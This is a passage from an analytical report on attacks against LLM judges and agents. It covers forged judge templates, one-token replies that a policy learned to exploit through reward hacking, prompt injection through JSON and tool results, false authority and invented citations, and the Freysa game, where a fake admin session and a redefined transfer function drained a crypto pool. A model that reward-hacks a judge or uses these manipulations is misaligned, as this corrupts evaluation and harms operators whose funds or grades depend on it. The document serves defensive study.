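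| Benchmark | Forgery alone | Forgery with prefix | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The figures in the last column date from before October 2024. AlpacaEval adjusts for length because judges tend to favour long answers, and this adjustment raised the cheat's win rate. Without it, the forgery alone had a win rate of 59.5%.

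Llama-3 judges responded differently. The forgery alone had a win rate of 2.9% with the 8B model as judge and 0.4% with the 70B model, but adding a prefix found by search raised it to about 95% on both. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were harder to mislead because they were worse at following instructions. That may be part of the reason, though the forgery alone did worse against the larger, more capable model.

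### Failed defences and later benchmarks

One of the two defences Zheng and colleagues tested was to keep the real template secret and publish only paraphrases of it. They searched for a prefix using four paraphrased templates, and it still had a 92.1% win rate on the official one. But the judge was Llama-3-8B, on which the searched prefix accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a secret template would have stopped the hand-written forgery on GPT-4.

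The other defence was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The limit was set at the highest perplexity among the reference model's own answers, to avoid rejecting honest ones. The forgery stayed below this limit, probably because it is mostly ordinary template text.

AlpacaEval seems to have stopped soon afterwards. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded in March 2025 that AlpacaEval's code had last changed on 27 December 2024, and Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* gives the same date for the last official leaderboard. Arena-Hard-Auto continued with a second version, which, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, has 500 new prompts and 250 creative writing tasks, uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and can adjust for style, such as answer length. The newer judges may resist forgeries better, but adjusting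 for style does not address forgeries.

In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) tested attacks on the second version of Arena-Hard-Auto, using newer judges. Attacking models searched for a fixed text that would beat real answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. With the whole prompt in one message, the texts they found won on average 0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.4, 2% by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10% by the small open model Qwen3-8B. These results are encouraging, but each search lasted only seven rounds, and Gros and Gleave did not try a forgery written by hand for that template.

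Some benchmarks have no boundary for an attacker to forge. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, found that WebArena's judge prompt inserts the agent's answer with no markers between it and the rubric.

### Nearly empty replies that pass as correct

A reply can also fool a judge without giving it an order or imitating a template. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's reply, and a verdict of "yes" earned the model a reward. The replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On new questions, 94% of the replies contained only a heading introducing a thought process. The judge accepted about 90% of the trained model's replies as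 correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such replies on five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to general reasoning. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The others were openings such as a promise to work step by step, or the word for "solution" in one of four languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted them, on average and for the worst combination of reply and question set.

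| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judge models solve the question themselves. They noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did this and then compared the reference answer with its own solution instead of the student model's reply. When the two match, the verdict is "yes" regardless of what the reply contains.

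To test this, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average error fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 54% to zero on olympiad problems. But on one set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so there must be another cause. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the judge's tendency to solve the question as the root cause, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a claim.

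Telling the judge not to solve the question does not reliably fix the problem. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, had that instruction in its prompt and still accepted a blank space as the answer to 67% of the problems in one mathematics set.

### Retraining the judge

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on many empty openings labelled as wrong. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged answers, had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task without solving anything. They added these examples to the original set and trained Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000. None of the ten test replies appeared among the added examples.

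The retrained judge accepted almost none of the empty replies and agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. Ordinary judge training on the original 160,000 examples had already reduced the average error to 1.1% (see the last two rows of the table). Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining error, including the worst case of 11.5%.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) looked for replies beyond those ten. Their program built short strings from words that the judge itself was likely to produce next. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, over 90% of the questions had at least one string in the collection that fooled the judge. This overstates how well each string worked, because a collection could contain hundreds of them. The median success rate of a single string was 30%. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge did fairly well by the same any-string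 measure, with errors on 2% to 10% of questions.

These strings replaced the whole answer, which is realistic for a model in training but less so for a student. When Li, Wu and Liu instead appended them to a wrong solution, the average success rate was 58% on Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero on Zhao and colleagues' judge.

Retraining the judge also helped in the setting where the problem first appeared. With an ordinary Qwen3-30B judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed into replies that exploited the judge, but none did with a judge retrained on the discovered strings. Across these runs and ten on school arithmetic, 88% of the wrong answers that the ordinary judge accepted were empty. A simple check for blank submissions would have caught those, but not the replies of a few ordinary words.

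### Panels of judges

Different texts fool different judges, so it may help to use several judges at once. In *LLMs: You Can't Please Them All*, a contest on the data science site Kaggle, entrants wrote short essays intended to make a group of language-model judges disagree as much as possible.

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) describes the winning entry, which began with a long string of rare words, followed by an order to print one score and a made-up computer command that would produce a different one. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that the rare words overload the model. Their results don't support this, because a plain order succeeded more often than one preceded by rare words on all five models they tested.

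They also compared single judges with panels that used the majority verdict or the median score. An attack counted as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict. The last column shows an attack that a program improved over many rounds.

| Judge | Plain order | Searched attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 72.3% |
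| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |
| Panel of five | 18.7% | 26.8% |
| Panel of seven | 12.4% | 19.3% |

The panels did better than any single judge, but the size of the improvement is hard to explain. If an attack fools each judge independently with probability *p*, it fools a majority of five with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

This is 16% for *p* = 0.3, which is better than a single judge, but 68% for *p* = 0.6, which is worse. The same calculation with the five different rates for the plain order gives about 49%, far above the reported 18.7%. The panels needed 60% agreement to decide, so some attacks may have ended in no decision instead of a false one. The study reports panels of seven although it lists only five models. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how much protection a panel gives, and the arithmetic suggests that adding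 easily fooled models can make a panel worse.

Asking one model several times does not replace a varied panel. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance of empty replies rose from 13% to 88%. They changed the reasoning and the voting together, so the rise may come mainly from the reasoning, but the voting did not prevent it.

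Maloyan and Namiot also recommend asking judges to compare two answers instead of scoring one. That did not protect AlpacaEval, whose judge compared two answers every time.

### Markers, encodings and fixed verdicts

An operator can make a template harder to imitate by surrounding each answer with a new random marker. Even a student who has read the whole prompt can't copy the marker, because it didn't exist when they wrote the answer. This should stop exact copies of the template, such as the one that got past the improved grader in Taiwan. It doesn't stop empty replies, which contain no marker, and a model may accept a marker that is only similar.

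*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that models accept approximate boundaries between pieces of data. In one example, the body of an email contains text shaped like a second email from a trusted sender. The agent receives its emails in JSON, a standard format for labelled fields, and the software puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the body, so an ordinary program would treat the forged email as part of the body. Language models often treated such forgeries as real fields, and attacks on JSON data succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases across six models. Encoding the answer as a separate field therefore protects the software that reads the field, but not necessarily the model.

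Reserved tokens are the control tokens that separate messages in a chat. If a student types the text of one and the software converts it into the actual token, the answer appears to end the user's turn. An operator can remove this text before it reaches the model and has little reason not to, but the benefit depends on the judge. When Li, Wu and Liu discarded every string with a role marker, special symbol, answer label or verdict word, Omni-Judge's error rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also caused errors. A filter this strict would also be hard to use in a real course, where honest answers often contain words such as "yes" and "answer".

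Gros and Gleave tried a stronger form of separation by putting the answer in a separate message that looked like the result of a tool call, since developers such as OpenAI train models to give tool results the least authority. They expected this to help, but it clearly increased the attack success rate in 29 of 60 comparisons and reduced it in one. When models judged whether a school arithmetic answer was correct, the rate rose from 28% to 60% on GPT-5.4 and from 58% to 91% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of the successful attacks claimed that someone had already checked the answer. Gros and Gleave suspect that models are more likely to accept such claims in a tool result, because tools are often a reliable source of facts in training.

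A warning in the system prompt that the answer might be manipulative worked better for some judges, reducing the rate to 2% on GPT-5.4 and 36% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse with the warning (52%) than with a single message and no warning (43%).

Restricting the verdict to a few fixed values prevents impossible scores and stops a judge from adding text that could confuse the parser. This matters for MT-Bench, whose parser takes the first score it finds, even if the judge is only quoting it. Success rates often fell considerably when Gros and Gleave made the parser take the last score instead. But AlpacaEval's judge already had to choose between two letters, and Zhao and colleagues' judges between "yes" and "no". In both cases the attack produced a permitted verdict, so parsing could not have shown that it was false.

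## Claims of authority and false expert endorsements

People appeal to authority in two ways. Some claim authority over the tool so that it will obey them, as when a user of a college's help-desk chatbot claims to be its administrator and asks for another student's marks. Others cite an expert so that the grader will believe an answer is right, as when a student writes in a quiz answer that a physics professor has confirmed it. A program can check whether someone is an administrator without involving the model, but to mark the quiz, the model has to read the whole answer, including the sentence about the professor.

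### Ranking instructions by their source

Developers respond to claims of authority mainly with the instruction hierarchy, which means training a model to rank instructions by their source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, whoever wrote it. Their ranking puts the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier replies, and the results of tool calls last.

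A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. A car dealer's chatbot should agree to speak Spanish when a customer asks, but not to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both kinds of case. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to reply as if the whole request had come from the operator. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if that was impossible.

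Training on these examples improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack left out of the training, compared with a similar model trained without them. One of the tests used messages from Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a password. In a published example, the player's message imitates a system notice, exempts the chat from the usual rules and calls the player an authorised user. The comparison model printed the password, but the model trained on the hierarchy refused.

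The training also made the model better at refusing jailbreaks, although the training data included none. The ranking can't explain this, because the test placed the jailbreaks in the system prompt, where they had the highest rank. The model may simply have become more likely to treat prompts as attacks. It also refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, and harmless questions about its system prompt, more often than before.

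An instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, but a claim of authority may not conflict with any of them. Suppose the help desk's system prompt allows administrators to see any student's marks. A user who claims to be an administrator accepts this rule and claims to qualify under it. If the model believes the user, it can put the operator's rule first and still hand over the marks.

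### Simple conflicts between operator and user

Models from 2024 often failed to follow the ranking even when nobody was trying to deceive them. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of conflicting formatting instructions, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs and also tested each pair with the system and user instructions swapped. The first column below shows how often each model followed a single instruction with no conflict, averaged over short and long prompts.

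| Model | Followed a single instruction | Followed the system prompt in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 10% |

These figures probably overstate the security problem, because a user who wants a shorter reply than the operator's default is making an ordinary request, and many operators would want the model to agree. But stating that the model must always follow the operator's instruction did not fix the problem. The best result with that wording was 64%, from GPT-4o on short prompts.

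Geng and colleagues also labelled the two instructions and added a sentence stating which one took priority. GPT-4o mini followed the prioritized instruction 71% of the time when that sentence was in the system prompt and 81% when it was in the user's message. If a statement of priority works at least as well when it comes from the user, someone falsely claiming authority can use one too.

OpenAI reports that overall compliance with its published rules rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, with improvements in respecting the ranking of instructions. These percentages cover all the behaviour in those rules, including tone, so they don't measure how often an impostor would succeed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends instruction-hierarchy training to five levels and penalises violations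 near the top more heavily.

### OpenAI's rules on claimed authority

OpenAI sets out its version of the hierarchy in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how its models should behave. The top level is a set of fixed rules that nobody can override, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, the developer's, the user's, and finally defaults that the context can change. Quoted text and tool results have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants them some.

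The application, not the model, sets the role of each message. Someone who types a claim to be the developer is therefore still writing a user message, and under these rules the claim adds no authority. Under the document, the model also should not let lower-level text influence how it interprets higher-level principles.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary comparing the two versions, the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged, and manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk. A model often can't check a claim that its task is only a simulation or an evaluation. Under the revised text, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real despite such a claim, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise.

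Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that, under the revision, the model should also use more judgement, working out what OpenAI, developers and users want instead of obeying to the letter. This could help a model recognise that no college wants strangers to see its students' marks. It could also help an impostor, since a good story might change the model's view of what the operator wants. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

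### Why a login settles what the model cannot

A true claim to be an administrator can look exactly like a false one, because the model can't check an identity card, recognize a voice or look up who is typing. The 2025 Model Spec notes that in applications built on OpenAI's models, the model can't tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. Confident jargon is weak evidence, because an attacker can copy it. Putting a password in the system prompt for the model to check creates another weakness, because attackers can extract it, as the Gandalf players did. False administrator sessions and claims that a tool is in maintenance mode both exploit the model's inability to verify what it is told.

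The program around the model has better information about who the user is. When someone signs in, it checks their password or other credentials and links the session to an account. If the model later requests a student's marks, ordinary code looks up what that account may see and blocks the request if the account lacks permission. Access therefore depends on the account's permissions, whether or not the model believes the user's claim to be an administrator.

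The operator can also put the user's verified role in the system prompt so that the model can respond accordingly. This is safe only if the role comes from the account records. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes correct labelling as a security requirement, because models learn to give more weight to whatever the program marks as privileged. If the help desk copied an editable job title from the user's profile into the system prompt, a student could change the title and be treated as an administrator.

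A login identifies the user but not the author of everything the model reads. Suppose a real administrator asks the chatbot to summarise a forum post in which a student has hidden an instruction. Any tool call that follows will have the administrator's permissions, so the permission check will allow it. The chatbot is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

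A quiz login proves only that the user is a student. The student writes everything in the answer field, so the grader has no reason to accept a claim of authority there, even if it is worded officially.

### Expert labels that judges don't mention

An expert's name can sway a judge even when the text doesn't claim any authority to give the judge orders. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six models two answers to the same question, followed by an invented sentence about who wrote each. The model had to choose the better answer and give a reason. The researchers then swapped the two sentences and asked again. They used 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of creative texts.

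In one comparison on the Reddit explanations, one answer was labeled as an expert's and the other as coming from an unknown source. GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when that answer had the expert label than when it had the unknown-source label. When the expert label was replaced with a human-author label, the difference was 7 points. GPT-4o never mentioned the label in its reasons.

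Gender labels shifted choices by no more than 6 points, in no consistent direction, which gives a rough idea of how large a shift could be due to chance. The 18-point shift is well outside that range, but the 7-point shift is barely outside it. The paper ranks the expert label above the human label and the human label above the machine label, but it gives a figure for the expert label only for GPT-4o, so the expert label's top rank is based on one model.

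Labels describing the author as educated or uneducated had much larger effects, especially on the creative texts:

| Judge | Shift towards the "educated" author | Reasons that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 points | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 points | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 points | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 points | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 8 points | 1.5% |

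The design compares only the two labelled versions, so it can't show whether the judges rewarded the educated author or penalised the uneducated one. Either would be a mistake, since the texts had not changed.

A teacher who reads the grader's reasons would miss most of this bias. The reasons can also make bias look larger than it is. On the Reddit explanations, 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons mentioned the author's ethnicity, but the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

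### From a first-year student to a physician

Models also respond to how senior an expert is. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. They asked each question once on its own and eight times with an added line saying that someone thought the answer was, for example, B. This person had one of four levels of expertise and endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one.

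The clearest pattern came from DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B on one set of medical questions, where it answered 54.3% correctly without help. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Endorser | Endorsed the right answer | Endorsed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

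A physician's endorsement of a wrong answer cut the model's accuracy to 18.7% and made the model more confident in its choices. The model did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when nobody did. It may have treated a beginner's opinion as a reason to choose a different answer, or the extra line may have disrupted it in some other way. Qwen2.5-14B certainly responded to more than the opinion itself, because its accuracy on the algebra questions rose by 11.4 points when a professor endorsed a wrong answer.

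Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as easy to sway as other models. Their method doesn't really test this, because they read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, before the model could write out any reasoning.

### Invented citations

A made-up study may lend a student's answer as much credibility as a famous supporter would. Yin, Wu and colleagues tested this in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026) with 500 questions about common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. A separate model added invented citations and scholarly language to the false answers and rewrote the true ones to sound casual or unsure. Three judges then had to pick the correct answer.

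The researchers also tried two remedies. In one, they warned the judge in advance that judges tend to favour answers with citations. In the other, they had the judge check its first decision for this bias and then decide again. The table shows how often each judge chose the true answer.

| Judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
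| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The unsure wording of the true answers could have caused some of the errors, but a related test suggests the citations mattered more. Yin and colleagues drew on the same collection of questions and again made the true answers sound doubtful, but this time they made the false ones sound completely certain without adding citations. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 99.0% of the time, and the other two judges over 92%.

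The warning corrected 62 of Opus's 106 errors, while the self-review corrected only 28. In many of the remaining cases, the self-review correctly identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but concluded that the judge had chosen the answer for its relevance. In one case, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The self-review noted that the paper was fraudulent but still accepted the answer that the paper had documented a link with vaccination, because this answered the question more directly.

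The warning may be less effective than it looks, because the false answer had the citations in every pair. A judge that rejected every answer with citations would have scored 100%. Testing whether the warning improves judgement or just reverses the bias would also require pairs in which the true answer has the citations.

A citation can also lower an answer's score. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models score single answers out of 10 with a detailed rubric. Adding wrong or irrelevant references to good answers lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 3.94, about as much as adding a factual error did. The size of the drop is puzzling because the researchers had supposedly kept only altered answers that a GPT-4o judge scored at 9 or above. Still, the result shows that a bad reference can lower a score when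 the rubric rewards relevance. Most quiz graders also score one answer at a time, so this setup is closer to theirs than one where the model chooses between two answers.

Some models seem to become more suspicious of any claim with a citation. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, asked seven models about true and false claims, with and without citations. An invented citation on a true claim raised every model's error rate, by 3.2 to 22.3 percentage points. The increase was 19.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On false claims, invented citations made these two models and Llama 3.1 8B more accurate. A tendency to reject claims more often when they have citations would explain both results.

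An invented article in a minor journal had about as much effect as one in a famous journal, whereas the endorser's seniority made a large difference on the medical questions. The tasks differ in too many ways to tell why, but a student who invents a source probably gains little by attributing it to a famous journal.

### When expertise should count

Giving weight to expertise is often sensible. The physician's endorsements moved DeepSeek's accuracy to 92.4% when they were right and 18.7% when they were wrong. If a physician is right with probability *r*, the model's expected accuracy is

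92.4*r* + 18.7(1 − *r*),

which is higher than its unaided 54.3% whenever *r* is above about 0.48. Real physicians would presumably be right more often than that on medical exam questions, so a model that couldn't consult anything else would do well to listen to them.

The calculation assumes that the physician exists and gives an honest opinion. In a quiz, the student decides whether to mention a professor, so the question is how often such notes accompany right answers compared with wrong ones. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the note should change the grader's estimate as follows:

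odds of being right after reading the note = odds before × (share of right answers with a note / share of wrong answers with a note).

Suppose a grader thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and the answer comes with a note saying a professor approved it. If students add such notes to 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the note shouldn't change the grader's estimate. If they add them to 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the chance that the answer is right falls to 25%. The professor's expertise doesn't affect either estimate, because nobody has shown that the professor read the answer.

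Unlike a false expert endorsement, a teacher's reference answer comes from the operator, so the grader should normally defer to it even if the model would have answered differently. Some judges give reference answers too little weight, as Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

Marking an answer also differs from answering a question. A doctor's opinion can help a model choose a diagnosis when the evidence is incomplete, but a grader has the student's whole answer and the criteria, and the marks are for what the student wrote. If the explanation about the spoons is wrong, even a genuine endorsement from a professor doesn't earn the mark.

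If the program adds the author's name, job or qualifications to the grader's prompt, operators can simply leave them out, as schools do when they mark exams anonymously. Endorsements that students write into their answers are harder to remove, especially in essays, where citing experts may be part of the task. Software can check whether a cited paper exists, which would catch many invented citations. But Wakefield's retracted paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism would pass that check, so someone still has to judge whether a source is sound and supports the claim.

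## The Freysa game: a false administrator session that released $47,000

Freysa was a chat agent that controlled a pool of cryptocurrency under a rule never to give it away. People paid to try to talk it into breaking the rule, and anyone who succeeded won the whole pool. The game opened on 22 November 2024, and 195 people had sent 482 messages by the end, the last of which won, according to Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*. The winner pretended to open an administrator's session, but this was only one part of the message and perhaps not the most important.

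### Rules, prompt and functions

The first message cost $10, and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a limit of $4,500. Message *n* therefore cost 10 × 1.0078ⁿ⁻¹ dollars, which gives about $420 for the 482nd message and an average of about $110 across all 482. Reports put the final price slightly higher, at $444 or $449, perhaps because players paid in ether, whose dollar value kept changing. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 70% of the fees went into the prize pool.

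ForkLog's *AI Bot Challenge*, first written while the game was running, describes a timer that started at the 150th message and restarted with each new one. If the timer ran out, the last sender would get 10% of the pool and all the players would share the rest. Some people may therefore have sent messages with little hope of persuading the agent.

The source code and the system prompt were public. Starlog's *Freysa* gives a longer version of the prompt than most news reports. It instructed the agent to decide whether to send the user money, forbade it to agree under any circumstances, and warned that agreeing would count as failure whatever anyone said. It also said the rule could not change. The agent's two functions were approveTransfer, which paid the pool to the sender of the current message, and rejectTransfer, which left the money where it was. ForkLog describes the model as open-source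 but does not name it.

### Attempts that failed

Some players posed as security auditors who had found a critical flaw that needed immediate action, according to Bitcoinist. Others argued that a transfer would not break any rule, or searched the prompt for a loophole. One player told the agent that approving the transfer would go beyond mere compliance and help build trust. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* quotes the agent telling another player that the proposal was imaginative but conflicted with the core directive.

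These players gave many different reasons, but all of them were clearly asking for the money, so the model could match each request to the rule against sending it.

### The message that won

The winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, began with lines formatted to look as though the current session had ended and a new one had opened in an administrator's terminal. The next lines set rules for the reply. It had to consist of a function call alone, with no refusal, apology or explanation. The message then agreed that the agent's main task was to protect the treasury, and gave its own account of what the two functions were for:

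| Function | What it did | What the message said it was for |
|---|---|---|
| approveTransfer | Paid the pool to the player | Accepting money into the treasury |
| rejectTransfer | Left the pool untouched | Refusing withdrawals |

Only the first of these descriptions was false. The message added that incoming money did not break the agent's rule and that the agent should not reject it. It ended with an offer to contribute $100. The model called approveTransfer, and the program sent the player the entire pool of 13.19 ether, worth about $47,000.

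The rule forbade sending money, but under the new definition, approving the player's offer of $100 would send nothing, and refusing it would cost the treasury $100. A model that accepted the definition could therefore release the pool while appearing to follow its rule. An instruction hierarchy, which would rank the operator's rule above the player's message, helps here only if the model also rejects the player's description of the function.

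The ban on refusals may also have helped because the reply could contain only a function call, which left the model no room to write out reasoning that might have exposed the trick. The game produced one result for the whole message, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The win probably wasn't a fluke, though, because The Block reports that someone won a second game, with a $12,920 prize, in a similar way.

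### The check that the game left out

The false definition changed what the model believed about approveTransfer, but the function still paid money out of the treasury. When the model called it, the program knew that the payer was the treasury, the recipient was the player and the amount was the whole pool. A few lines of ordinary code could have used those facts:

```
when the model calls approveTransfer:
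    if the money would leave the treasury:
        refuse the transfer
```

This check doesn't read the conversation, so no message could have changed its result. But every call to approveTransfer sent money out, so the check would have blocked every call and nobody could have won. The developers left it out because the game was about whether words alone could release the money. According to Starlog, the project's documentation says safety developers routinely break system prompts, which suggests that the game's developers expected someone to succeed. An ordinary business has no reason to take this risk. Geftic, an expert quoted in PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI's Achilles' Heel, Experts Say*, recommends passing withdrawals and similar requests to a human.

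A working payment agent has to send some money, so its check needs a list of approved recipients and a spending limit. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured the effect of such a check. Between March and August 2026, people competed for up to $6,500 by trying to make a simulated bank's agent pay someone it shouldn't. Uchibeke replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with and without code that compared each payment with a written policy.

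Three of the contest's five levels allowed payments to some recipients and forbade all others. At those levels, the models made forbidden payments in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check (0.18%) and in none of the 69,297 runs with it. Of the runs with the check, 25,370 still included a permitted payment.

Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but the reported zero is easy to believe. Code that compares a recipient with a list will not pay anyone who isn't on it, unless the list or the code contains a mistake. The check doesn't assess whether an approved recipient deserves the money, so an attacker could still persuade the agent to make an unjustified payment to someone on the list.

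The contest also suggests why p0pular.eth succeeded where the supposed auditors failed. Claims of authority were the most common kind of attack, but without the check they led to forbidden payments in only 18 of 36,551 runs at those three levels. Forged tool results succeeded far more often. In 103 attempts, players included text that looked like output from the bank's own verification tool approving the recipient. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations, 111 of 1,441 runs ended in a forbidden payment, and seven of the 14 models made at least one. Like the message to Freysa, the forged result gave the model false information without trying to change the agent's rule.

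### One success in 482 attempts

One success in 482 messages is a rate of about 0.2%. As with the Taiwanese students' repeated runs, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance per attempt. With *p* = 0.002 and *n* = 482, this is about 62%, so an agent that resists 99.8% of messages is more likely than not to lose its money in a game of this length. At the same rate, the chance would be 0.2% for an exam that accepts one submission and about 15% for the 80 or so runs that each student had in Taiwan.

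| Chance per attempt | One submission | 80 attempts | 482 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 15% | 62% |
| 1% | 1% | 55% | 99% |

If 482 students each submitted one exam answer containing an attack, the chance that at least one attack worked would also be 62%. But a successful student would gain only a better mark, while one successful attack on Freysa emptied the pool.

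The rising fee made it unprofitable to keep sending messages blindly. The last player paid $449 for a chance to win about $47,000, and so needed odds of roughly 1 in 105 to break even, ignoring the smaller prize from the timer. That is nearly five times the 0.2% rate, so anyone still paying near the end had reason to believe their message was better than average.

The 62% figure is only a rough guide, because the attempts were not independent. Players wrote in a shared chat and could abandon arguments that had already failed. ForkLog notes that earlier messages also influenced the model, so one player's failure could make the next attempt easier or harder.

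To allow for this, the calculation needs a separate probability for each message, *p*ᵢ, which is the chance that message *i* succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Later attempts are more likely to succeed when players learn from earlier failures, and less likely when they copy earlier messages. Suppose a message has a 0.2% chance of exposing a weakness in a model that always answers it the same way. If 482 people send that message, the chance that any of them succeeds is still 0.2%, because they have in effect made one attempt.

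The 140 forbidden payments in Uchibeke's contest came from only 24 of 790 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. This is partly because each attack ran on many models, but it also means that a few people found nearly all the attacks that worked.

### The Grok wallet

On 4 May 2026, a payment bot sent 3 billion DRB tokens to a stranger from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) values the tokens at about $200,000, though other estimates are as low as $150,000. The bot belongs to Bankr, a service that creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it and carries out transfers requested in ordinary language.

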